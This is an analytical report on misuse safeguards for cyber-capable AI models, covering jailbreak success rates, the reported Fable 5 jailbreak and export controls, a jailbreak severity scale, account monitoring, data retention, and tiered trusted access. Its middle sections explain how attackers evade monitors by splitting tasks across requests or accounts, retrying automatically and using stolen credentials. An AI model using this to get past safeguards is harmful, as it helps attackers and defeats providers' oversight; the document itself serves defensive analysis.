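The assumption behind this calculation is doubtful, mainly because some requests are easier to get through than others. Imagine instead that 77.8% of requests succeed on 5% of tries and the rest never succeed. That invented case gives the same score at 200 tries but very different results elsewhere:

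| Tries allowed | Every request succeeds 0.75% of the time | 77.8% of requests succeed 5% of the time, the rest never |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7% | 31% |
| 50 | 31% | 72% |
| 200 | 78% | 78% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 78% |

In the first case, an attacker who keeps trying eventually gets past the safeguards on everything, while in the second, the attacker succeeds quickly or not at all, and extra tries mostly don't help. Franco's results were closer to the second case. Successful attacks usually worked within one or two rounds of revision, and further rounds added little. The models and attacks were different, so these results are only a hint about GPT-5.3-Codex.

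Tries can also affect one another. A monitor that blocks a message once will probably block it again, which makes simple repetition less useful than the formula implies. But an attacker who learns from each refusal may do better on later tries, which makes repeated attempts more useful than it implies. The provider may also close the account before the attacker reaches 200 tries.

Long tasks should favor the defender, because the attacker has to avoid detection at every exchange instead of succeeding once. The monitoring system for GPT-5.6 caught 80.6% of the cases in OpenAI's deliberately difficult cyber test. If it missed each harmful exchange independently at that rate, an attacker would get through three in a row less than 1% of the time. But AISI's jailbreaks lasted through whole tasks. A jailbreak that gets past the monitor once evidently tends to keep getting past it, so a provider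 can't calculate its protection over a long task as if each miss were independent.

### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026, a jailbreak led the US government to restrict a commercial model. At the time, there was no agreed way to judge how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, on June 9. Within days, an AI hacker said he had jailbroken Fable 5, and Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

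Amazon researchers separately reported a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. After learning of the report, the government imposed export controls on June 12 that barred foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, notes that the controls covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

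Anthropic described the problem at the time as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" (Willison, 2026). It then tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done in the report. Models that could find the same flaws included Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. All eight models tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including the small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had unlocked only work within its safety margin, which is harmless-looking work that it blocks as a precaution.

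Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reported that a senior official blamed Anthropic's reaction to concerns about the release and said this "recklessness" had damaged the government's trust. This complaint is separate from whether the jailbreak was dangerous, since a company can respond badly to a minor flaw. But a government that has lost trust in a company may not want to rely on its assurance that the flaw is minor.

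Anthropic's comparison shows that other models could match what the Amazon researchers had obtained, but it doesn't rule out that the same technique could have obtained more. But Anthropic says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

Cody argued that the government's reversal showed how hard it was to sustain a restriction while comparable capabilities remained available elsewhere. That argument applies to the flaws Amazon reported, but it would not apply to a jailbreak that exposed the full abilities of Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws. The order also took Mythos 5 away from the selected defenders who were using it, although the reported jailbreak concerned Fable 5's safeguards. Some American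 organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after government approval on June 26.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and users began to regain access on July 1 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). By then Anthropic had added the classifier that blocks the reported technique. It had also promised to give the government earlier access to models and safeguards, and to tell officials promptly about significant jailbreaks.

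### Grading a jailbreak

After the suspension, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0, for findings of no practical concern, to CJS-4, for critical ones. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. The rating depends on four axes:

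| Axis | What it asks | What scores low | What scores high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Results that other available tools can match | Results that greatly speed up even experts |
| Breadth | On how many offensive tasks does it work? | A single vulnerability | Many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much work turns the known technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
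| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | Months of specialist work, or a secret that a trusted tester keeps | A technique that is already public |

The evaluator adds up the four scores to get an initial level. The final rating can be higher than this level but not lower. Anthropic might raise it, for example, if the jailbreak revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software or if no fix was possible soon. A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain gets a final rating of CJS-0, however easy or well known it is.

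Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw disclosed in December 2021 in widely used logging software. In its example, a jailbreak that let a model find the flaw at that time, when no other tool could, would have been serious. If a jailbroken model found it today, the jailbreak would be rated CJS-0, because every scanner already detects the flaw and attackers would gain nothing.

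This is a sensible way to measure uplift, and it explains why Anthropic considered the Amazon finding minor. If weaker models could do the same work, the capability gain was close to zero. But the rule can make a growing danger look smaller. When several companies release models that can write a certain kind of exploit, each can rate a jailbreak of its own model as minor because the others' models can do the same, even though attackers may be able to do much more than they could a year earlier. A provider could use the scale to decide which jailbreak to fix first, but a government would also need to know what attackers can do with all the available models combined.

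A smaller problem is that Anthropic gives a jailbreak a low score for ease of weaponisation if it needs skilled prompting and many retries. Retries are an obstacle for someone working by hand, but much less of one for an attacker who can automate them, unless the provider notices the failed attempts.

On June 30, Anthropic said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. In September, it reported no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1. That doesn't rule out a high-severity jailbreak, which would fall just below critical on the severity scale.

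### From red-team hours to an estimate of risk

A misuse safety case is a structured argument that a model's safeguards keep the risk of misuse acceptably low. Red-team results are only its starting point. To get from there to an estimate of harm, a provider has to answer several more questions:

1. How much effort does it take to find a useful jailbreak?
2. How many people would try to misuse the model, and how many of them would make that much effort?
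3. How long would a jailbreak keep working before the provider fixed it or closed the account?
4. How often would an attacker with a working jailbreak cause serious harm that they could not have caused otherwise, and how great would the harm be?

Multiplying the answers gives a rough figure for expected harm. OpenAI's public argument for releasing GPT-5.3-Codex uses much the same reasoning but doesn't put numbers on most of the steps. OpenAI accepted that unknown universal jailbreaks might remain, but judged the risk small enough because finding one would be difficult, its monitoring could still catch whoever used it, and its bug bounty and repair programs could deal with any that became public.

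The first reason depends heavily on whose jailbreaking time is used in the estimate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people a year want to misuse a model, and that 200 of them would spend at least ten hours trying, including ten who would spend 229 hours. About ten people would succeed if a jailbreak takes 229 hours, the average in OpenAI's own campaign, and about 200 if it takes ten hours, as it did for AISI. Using AISI's time makes the estimated risk 20 times higher for the same model and safeguards.

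Neither figure is clearly the right one. Most criminals are less skilled at jailbreaking than AISI's experts, and they don't have a provider's help. But they can work for longer and share what they find. Once somebody publishes a jailbreak, others can use it with almost no effort, so the difficulty of finding it protects only against the first user. From then on, the estimate depends mostly on the third question, how fast the provider notices and responds.

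A test that finds no jailbreaks is also weaker evidence than it seems. If a team finds none in 1,000 hours, the 95% upper bound on the rate is still one every 333 hours, assuming jailbreaks are found at a steady rate. That is not much rarer than the rate in the GPT-5.3-Codex campaign. OpenAI doesn't say how many hours the four organisations spent testing Astra, so outsiders can't do this calculation for the newer model.

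It is also hard to measure how much a repair helps. When OpenAI blocks a jailbreak that a tester has reported, it removes one route, but how many remain is unknown. The repair has probably improved the whole system if testers then need much longer to find another jailbreak, but it may have fixed little beyond the reported example if they find one within hours, as AISI did with GPT-5.6. A safety case therefore needs to report how long testers took in each new round, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 gives only the description that it was often hours.

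Attackers who split a campaign into harmless-looking steps may not need a jailbreak. OpenAI calls this danger under-studied, and the number of hours red teams spend looking for jailbreaks does not measure how well safeguards resist it.

The last question, about harm, may be the hardest. Most people who get past the safeguards would probably do limited damage, but one of them might build an exploit that spreads by itself. A few rare successes would then account for most of the expected harm, and small errors in estimating their likelihood would matter more than anything a red team can measure in a few hundred hours. This is a good reason to treat a safety case for a model like Astra as a judgment to be revised regularly, and to keep testing after release, as OpenAI says it is doing.

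## Watching accounts over time

A safeguard that judges one message at a time can miss misuse even if it judges every message correctly. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) gives the example of people who get remote jobs under false identities. They ask a model to draft a cover letter and later to help with interview questions, as honest applicants also do. These requests are misuse only because of their shared purpose, so the provider has to look across many requests to find it.

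A cyber campaign can work the same way. The stranger who wants to break into a company's server might ask how a program handles logins one day, request a review of its open-source code another day, and ask for help with a networking script a week later. If all these requests come from one account, the provider needs only that account's history to connect them. If they come from several accounts, the provider must also link the accounts, using clues such as timing or similar wording. If the attacker splits the work between two providers, neither has the whole history.

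The hardest part of watching accounts over time is linking those that belong to the same person. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against attackers who split a forbidden task across accounts the provider could not link. None stopped these attacks while keeping wrongful blocks within the study's limits of 1% for honest requests resembling the attacker's and 0.5% for unrelated ones. One defence had exact information about what each request could contribute to a forbidden task, but it still failed because the traffic looks the same whether one person collects all the answers or several unrelated people do. Sun and colleagues conclude that a provider needs something more, such as reliable links between identities or a cost for each new one.

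### What a second flag adds

An account's history also helps distinguish misuse from false alarms. In the earlier invented example, where one conversation in 10,000 was harmful, fewer than 2% of flags were correct. If one user in 10,000 is malicious and the same detector flags both of a user's two conversations, the chance that the user is malicious rises to about 76%.

That jump depends on false alarms being random, which they aren't. A penetration tester who writes exploits for a living will set off the detector repeatedly, so a system that only counts flags will soon misclassify the tester as an attacker. A person or another system has to check what the flagged conversations were about.

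### From a flag to a ban

OpenAI's system cards for GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-6 Astra describe how the company moves from a suspicious message to a decision about an account:

1. The monitor flags a message or session, and the flag counts towards the account's record. In February 2026, OpenAI described this as a system of strikes.
2. Once an account reaches a set threshold, automated systems may examine it more deeply. They look for malicious intent or for escalation, such as repeated attempts to chain exploits or to search for vulnerabilities on a large scale.
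3. Human reviewers examine some of the high-risk cases.
4. OpenAI chooses a response. It can warn the user, add monitoring, apply stricter blocking, ask the user to apply for trusted access, withdraw the most advanced cyber capabilities, or suspend or ban the account.

The order of review and restriction differs between products, as do the thresholds. On the API, OpenAI may limit access while it is reviewing the activity, but it reviews first when safety identifiers let it single out one end user.

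The milder responses matter because OpenAI will often be unsure whether an account is being misused. It trained Astra with a second, stricter refusal boundary for accounts it considers higher risk. Under this boundary, the model refuses most of the dual-use work that OpenAI normally allows. This denies attackers much of the help that could pass for defensive work, and still lets honest users keep their accounts and apply for verification.

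OpenAI also gives its monitoring systems more context for these high-risk users. A request to explain a program's login code looks like maintenance on its own, but it looks more suspicious after requests about flaws in the same program and about a company that runs it. This context helps detect attacks split into separate tasks, but OpenAI adds it only after something has marked the account as high risk, so an attacker whose steps each look harmless may never trigger it.

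OpenAI itself calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" in a field where the same work can serve defence or attack.

### How much a ban reduces an attacker's chances

Account enforcement can still make a large difference to someone who needs many tries. AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.3-Codex implied a success rate of about 0.75% per try, if every try had the same chance, and a 78% chance of at least one success in 200 tries. As OpenAI describes it, that test covered the model and its monitor but not the risk of losing the account.

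Suppose, with invented figures, that the provider flags 5% of failed tries and bans the account at the third flag. On any try, the attacker succeeds with probability 0.0075, or fails and receives a flag with probability 0.9925 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0496. The remaining tries change nothing. The chance that a success comes before the next flag is therefore:

0.0075 / (0.0075 + 0.0496) ≈ 0.131

The attacker fails only if three flags come before the first success. The probability of that is (1 − 0.131)³ ≈ 0.656, so the attacker has about a 34% chance of succeeding before the ban. The provider more than halves the attacker's chances even though it misses 95% of the failed tries.

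The result changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Chance of success with one account |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
| The provider bans at the first flag | 13% |
| The provider flags 20% of failed tries | 11% |
| The ban takes effect 50 tries after the third flag | 55% |
| 77.8% of requests succeed on 5% of tries, and the rest never do | 69% |
| The attacker needs five successes | Under 0.1% |

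A slow ban is much less useful because an attacker with automated attempts could make another 50 while the case waits for review. Bans also do little against attacks that tend to work quickly or not at all, as in the fifth row. They work best against a campaign that needs several lucky answers, unless the attacker has a jailbreak that works on every request.

Banning accounts at the first flag would be very hard on honest users, even though it looks attractive in this table. If a detector wrongly flags 0.5% of a defender's requests, the defender will get a first flag after 200 requests on average and a third after 600. A busy coding agent could make that many requests quickly. Providers therefore need to review flags before banning anyone, even though the review gives real attackers more time.

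### The same attacker with new accounts

The 34% figure applies to an attacker with only one account. If a banned attacker can open another and start again with no flags, the chance of success rises with each account:

| Accounts available | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 34% |
| 2 | 57% |
| 3 | 72% |
| 4 | 82% |
| 5 | 88% |
| 10 | 99% |

An attacker with four accounts does better than one with 200 tries on a single account and no risk of a ban. An attacker who keeps opening accounts needs 133 tries on average to succeed once, the same number as if the provider never banned anyone. The bans spread those tries over about three accounts. The campaign that needs five successes also becomes possible, because the attacker keeps the answers from each banned account. It would take about 12 accounts on average.

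How much protection a ban gives therefore depends on how hard it is to get a new account. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) offers a way to include this difficulty in an estimate of risk, by comparing the time an attacker would need to cause harm with the time different people would be willing to spend. A ban that forces someone to find a new phone number and payment card might stop a casual attacker who would have spent another hour typing. It would be much less effective against the criminal services that register accounts automatically.

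Providers can make it harder for attackers to start again with a new account by recognising returning users, or by reserving their strongest capabilities for accounts that are hard to replace. But a provider that links accounts too readily will punish people for what somebody else did, since colleagues may share an office network and a family may share a payment card.

Stolen accounts are harder still, because the thief starts with somebody else's good record and a ban falls on the victim. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some of the attempted misuse the company has seen involved the theft or misuse of business customers' credentials. The provider may notice a theft if the account's behaviour suddenly changes, but only if it has kept some record of the account's earlier behaviour.

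### What zero data retention removes

Many businesses do not want the provider to keep that record. Banks, hospitals and law firms may hold information that only certain people can legally see, and their contracts may limit which suppliers can store it. Under zero data retention, the provider does not keep a request or its response after processing it.

The provider can still check each request as it passes. For organisations with zero data retention, OpenAI adds blocks on individual suspicious requests, which can cut off an answer partway through. OpenAI can also limit a user's or an organisation's access once suspicious activity reaches a threshold, so it must keep some tally of that activity even though it does not keep the text.

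A count of flags might show that an account received three this week, but without the conversations, a reviewer could not tell whether the requests were part of one plan. Steps that never raised a flag would leave even less to examine. Blocking more individual requests does not solve this, because splitting a task across several requests is designed to get past checks on each one.

OpenAI's separate monitor for agents that exceed their instructions has a similar weakness, even without zero data retention. Some API requests have no lasting label showing which conversation they belong to. OpenAI still checks these requests, but it cannot link them as parts of a single task or pause that task automatically.

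### Anthropic's 30-day rule

From June 9, 2026, Anthropic required prompts and outputs from Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability to be kept for 30 days on every platform that offers them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that repeated jailbreak attempts, espionage and data extortion may be visible only across many requests. The rule mainly affected organisations that had arranged for zero data retention. It changed little for ordinary consumer accounts, whose conversations Anthropic already kept.

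By default, nobody at Anthropic can open the conversations it retains. A small group of approved reviewers can do so through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and the system records each access in a log that they cannot alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. An attacker who works slowly could therefore still be active after Anthropic has deleted the record of any early steps that raised no flag.

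Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found these terms hard to accept. Anthropic worked with more than 100 of them on a replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will let customers store the data in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Automated systems will search a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse and stolen credentials, and send any flags to the customer, whose staff can investigate. Anthropic will not require review by its own employees.

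Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases during autumn 2026, and in October its program for security professionals still described it as unavailable. Until it arrives, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention, so Anthropic has given up their 30-day history before its replacement is ready. Anthropic may know these customers well enough to accept the risk, but even a trustworthy customer's credentials can be stolen.

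### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI's existing checks under zero data retention judged each interaction separately. In August, the company announced its own automated system, Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related interactions without letting OpenAI staff read them (*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026). When the system raises an alert, the customer receives it in full, while OpenAI sees only the category and severity unless the customer chooses to share more.

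According to OpenAI's current documentation, the company keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, or longer where the law or a need to prevent harm requires it. Customers with zero data retention can add Private Safety Processing if they provide storage they control. Under another arrangement, OpenAI stores the content in encrypted form but excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise.

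| Arrangement | Where the content is kept | Can automated systems compare requests over time? | Who can read flagged content |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, zero data retention alone | Nowhere after processing | No | Nobody at OpenAI |
| OpenAI, zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | Storage the customer controls | Yes | The customer |
| Anthropic, 30-day retention | Anthropic's systems or the cloud platform | Yes | Approved reviewers, where the platform supports review |
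| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (planned) | The customer's cloud account, if the customer chooses | Yes | The customer's staff |

The two substitutes are similar but differ in who acts on an alert. OpenAI itself decides whether to act against the customer, using the alert's category and severity, but it has little information for spotting a false alarm. Under Anthropic's plan, the customer's staff handle each flag they receive. They know whether an employee had permission to test a server, so they should make better decisions if they review the flags. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that security teams will have to staff the alert queue themselves.

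Sending alerts to the customer works well against a thief or a dishonest employee, since the customer wants to catch them too, but it is much weaker if the customer is the attacker. OpenAI reserves a stronger measure, Safety Retention, for cases where it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. For the models and customers it names, OpenAI can then store content that its classifiers flag and have people read it. It must notify the customer in writing first, which is fair to honest businesses but also warns a customer who is misusing the model.

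The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted in August that nobody outside OpenAI could yet check the company's claim that Private Safety Processing finds patterns without exposing content to staff. OpenAI's documentation has since referred readers to a technical white paper. Such a paper can help outsiders judge the privacy claim, but measuring how many attacks the system finds requires tests on realistic campaigns.

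### Why Amazon Bedrock has narrower cyber access

The same conflict explains why Bedrock's lack of human review excludes most of its customers from Anthropic's program for security professionals. Anthropic blocks fewer of members' requests, so it relies more on detecting misuse afterwards. Bedrock can retain the data, which stays with Amazon, but retaining it does not ensure that anyone reviews the flagged activity.

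Google's cloud platform also keeps the data in its own environment. But members of the program there turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model they use, and Anthropic makes its cyber access available.

Bedrock's one exception, for organisations exempt from data retention, seems backwards, because customers who accept retention cannot join. The likely reason is that Anthropic has already agreed to do without its own human review for the exempt group, whose members will be eligible for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Everyone else on Bedrock has to wait for a way to get flags reviewed, or reach Claude by another route, but their exclusion is not evidence of whether they are trustworthy.

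### The missing numbers

OpenAI's public figures on monitoring mostly measure how often a monitor recognises a harmful prompt or response in a difficult test. These figures are useful, but they do not show how often the company stops a malicious user. A monitor could miss most of an attacker's messages and still catch the account, or it could catch a message too late to prevent harm. The Astra system card describes in some detail how OpenAI may respond to misuse, but gives no figures for how many malicious accounts the company detects, how long detection takes or how often banned users return.

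Each of these could change the risk estimate as much as the changed assumptions did in the invented example. Without the real figures, an outsider cannot tell whether account enforcement is one of the strongest safeguards or mostly an inconvenience. The rate of wrongful suspensions matters too, because a provider could catch more attackers by suspending accounts on weaker evidence, which would also ban more defenders.

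Anthropic reports "substantial evidence of attempted misuse" in recent months, from ordinary fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks. This supports the case for monitoring, but a list of detected attempts cannot show how many went unnoticed.

Providers could measure some of this without revealing their thresholds. They could ask red-teamers to open ordinary accounts, imitate a campaign harmlessly, and record how much help they got before enforcement staff, who would not know about the test, stopped them. How often banned users return is harder to measure from a provider's own records, since a low count may mean only that the provider fails to recognise them. Red-teamers who returned under a new identity after every ban would give a better figure, because they would know how many times they had come back.

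## Reserving cyber capabilities for verified users

Bans do little to stop an attacker who can easily open another account, and classifiers cannot distinguish an attacker from a hired penetration tester who asks for the same exploit. Providers have responded to both problems by checking who their users are. A verified account is harder to replace after a ban. Through verification, the provider also learns what a prompt can't reliably show, such as the user's identity, employer and work.

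OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) demonstrates how responses differ by level of access. When a user asks for a working exploit for a published flaw, the ordinary GPT-5.5 service flags the chat or refuses, while the version for verified defenders writes the exploit. The user then asks the model to test the exploit on a live website. The defenders' version refuses, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI reserved for a smaller group under stronger checks, carries out the attack on a test service.

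Nothing in those prompts proves that the user owns the website, so OpenAI has to rely on what it learned when it approved the account and on the user's promise to do only authorised work. A provider learns a good deal from verification about who is asking but much less about whether they may test a particular system, so a real penetration tester can still attack one that nobody hired them to test.

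### The case for differential access

Policy researchers use the term differential access for giving defenders more of a powerful cyber capability than other people get, or giving it to them sooner. They argue that when a provider blocks a capability for everyone, some attackers can still use open-weight models slightly behind the frontier, steal a better model or, if they work for a government, build their own. Defenders who follow the rules go without the capability. A blanket block may therefore leave them weakest against the most capable attackers.

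How much access to give depends on the capability. A developer can promote low-risk tools to everyone, distribute riskier ones to users it has verified, and deny the most dangerous ones to all but a few. The right level of access also depends on how securely a defender would handle the tool and how many other people rely on its work. A large software supplier may do well on both counts. A small hospital is important to its patients, but its login may be easy to steal.

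That hospital needs more help than most, but if it had direct access, an attacker who broke into it could use that access too. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) proposes serving such defenders through security products, and states that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user has direct access to a model. Under this proposal, direct access to the less restricted models would go mainly to organisations that can protect that access.

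The largest trial of restricted access so far is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026 to give selected organisations its Mythos models before attackers had anything similar. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reports that the project grew in June from about 50 participants to about 200, including power, water and healthcare companies. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency reportedly received access too. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that a general release would need safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. A week later it released Fable 5 with classifiers that were strong but not very precise, as many defenders discovered.

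Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). Anthropic's own scans of open-source software added 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the flaws have been rated critical or high severity. But finding flaws early helps only if defenders repair them before attackers find them, and Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in October that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. The number of flaws found is good evidence that trusted access enables useful work, but much weaker evidence that it has made attacks less likely.

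### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber program is now called Daybreak and has had two tiers since August 2026. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on some general-purpose models for work such as malware analysis, incident response and patch testing. Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI trained specially for security, and covers vulnerability research and authorised attacks.

Applicants may have to describe their organisation, its security skills and the work they plan to do. OpenAI also considers whether an applicant could strengthen security more widely, and a commercial contract does not guarantee approval. Adults can apply for Blue as individuals, but only organisations can apply for Red. After approval, an administrator still has to enable Daybreak for particular users or projects. In Codex, the user then switches it on for a request.

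The current rules give less to Blue members as the models get stronger:

| Model | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation also has Red approval | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
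| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Reduced refusals, with separate approval |

GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released in November, has the tightest limits. According to *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026), OpenAI first offered it to a small number of approved customers because of concern that attackers could use it to make cyberattacks much more powerful. API requests must also come from internet addresses on an approved list.

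According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the company trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set. This should help when an agent moves from an authorised system to someone else's, but it offers little protection against a user who lies about the scope.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Until October, Anthropic ran two separate programs. Glasswing gave access to Mythos, while the original Cyber Verification Program reduced the safeguards on Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced one program with three tiers. Every tier includes Mythos, so a higher tier mainly permits more dangerous work.

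| | Defense | Red Team | Specialized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Authorised penetration tests, exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
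| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

An individual needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation supplies its legal name, address and registration number. Red Team applicants must also prove that they do offensive work. A testing firm can prove this with a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without either can qualify if it is at least a year old, has two certified testers, and provides public information about its services and evidence of recent work. An in-house team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

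The Specialized tier is for testing systems such as power grids, flight software and transfers between banks. Applicants must show that they have permission to test these systems and explain what the Red Team tier prevents them from doing. Running critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify an applicant. Anthropic prohibits some activities in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data, and any activity the user says is malicious.

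Anthropic reviews every new Specialized applicant together with the US government. Its help page does not name the agency or state whether the government can veto an applicant. Anthropic had already needed the government's permission before it restored Mythos 5 to selected organisations after the June export controls, according to *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (Moon, 2026). Existing Glasswing members move into the Specialized tier and need no new approval for current models.

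### What a tier unlocks

OpenAI has published how often its models complete security tasks with and without trusted access:

| Task | Model | Standard safeguards | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing an exploit to prove a flaw | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5% | 90% |
| Writing an exploit to prove a flaw | GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 92% |
| Red-teaming | GPT-5.6 Sol | 8% | 66% |
| Red-teaming | GPT-6 Astra | 7.4% | 76.9% |
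| Advanced cyber requests | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5% | 2.0% |

Blue makes a very large difference to the first two tasks but almost none to the third, which includes chaining exploits together and bypassing logins. This is probably because Blue removes the screening around Sol but not the refusals that OpenAI trained into it. Astra with Blue also completed only 3.5% of the advanced requests.

OpenAI trained a different model for the third kind of task, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is available through Red. It completed 95.0% of the advanced requests. Its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, had completed 57.3%, and security researchers had complained of persistent refusals.

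The jump from 2.0% to 95.0% reflects fewer refusals much more than greater skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than Sol on ExploitGym, but Sol did better on the harder ExploitBench in its standard setting and on a test of finding flaws and reporting them well. Red members get a somewhat more specialised model that refuses far less.

The extra freedom has helped fix software flaws. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two previously unknown flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that an attacker could have combined. OpenAI reported them to Google, which issued a fix. The model also found more than 400 flaws in a popular operating-system kernel that could give an intruder greater control.

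Astra's figures describe a configuration that many Blue members can't use. Under the current rules, Blue reduces refusals on Astra only inside an organisation that also has Red approval, so a self-employed defender with Blue gets the standard safeguards.

More importantly, all these percentages measure only what a tier unlocks. They don't show how much harm is prevented, how many attackers apply, how many get through or what they do next. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10,000 people want fuller access and 100 of them are malicious. Vetting rejects 90 of the malicious applicants and a tenth of the honest ones. Everyone then asks Astra once for an exploit and succeeds at the rate OpenAI's test found for their level of access.

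| Policy | Exploits for honest users | Exploits for malicious users |
|---|---|---|
| Standard safeguards for everyone | About 238 | About 2 |
| Fuller access for approved applicants | About 8,221 | About 11 |
| Fuller access for everyone | About 9,108 | About 92 |

Compared with opening the model to everyone, vetting users prevents almost 90% of malicious users' successes and keeps about 90% of honest users' successes. Compared with standard safeguards, vetting gives honest users about 35 times as many exploits, but it also gives malicious users nearly five times as many. Ten mistaken approvals account for most of the malicious users' exploits.

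Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how many of the honest members' exploits lead to repairs and how much damage each malicious exploit does. The example also overstates how well vetting works, because a malicious member would keep sending requests until somebody noticed. Each mistaken approval could therefore do far more harm than the table indicates.

### Four hard cases

A verified user can turn malicious. For example, a tester at an approved firm could decide to attack a company that never hired them. Their identity is genuine and their requests look like their normal work, so monitoring may not detect the misuse. Background checks can't predict what an employee will do later. Anthropic requires Red Team and Specialized organisations to attest that they carry out these checks, but it does not list this among the requirements for Defense.

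Verification still helps after misuse has occurred, because investigators can start with a named firm and a short list of staff. It also deters testers, who could lose their careers if caught. Anthropic limits the two higher tiers to the team named in the application, which reduces the number of people who could abuse the access. These measures are less likely to deter a tester who expects to disappear before being caught.

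An attacker who takes over a verified account gets its reduced safeguards and its good record. OpenAI includes compromised trusted identities in its threat model for Astra. The main protection is a login that resists phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into entering a password on a fake website. A hardware security key, a small physical device, responds only to the genuine site, so the user has no code to give away. OpenAI announced that it would require these keys for individual Daybreak accounts from September 1, 2026. In May it had let organisations attest instead that their own logins were phishing-resistant.

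Anthropic already requires phishing-resistant logins in its two higher tiers, and will require them from December 15 for Defense, the tier with no default limit on users. Until then, Defense members can use weaker forms of two-step login. They can also use API keys, codes that let software connect to the model, if each key expires within seven days. A stolen key could therefore work for up to a week.

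Stronger login security doesn't help if an intruder controls a computer where the member is already signed in. Anthropic asks for managed devices with malware protection only in the Specialized tier.

Independent researchers who look for security flaws have no company registration or security department to vouch for them. They can get Anthropic's Defense tier with a paid plan and an identity check. This tier gives them access to Mythos, including the newest version, and lets them confirm flaws. They can't get the Red Team tier, however skilled they are, so Anthropic may block work on exploits that it would allow at a testing firm.

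OpenAI offers Blue to the same researcher, but with standard safeguards on Astra and the GPT-6.2 models. The researcher would get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol and some older models. Requiring an organisation is a crude test of trustworthiness, since a company can have dishonest staff. But it gives the provider somebody to hold responsible, and a business with a history is harder to replace than a personal account.

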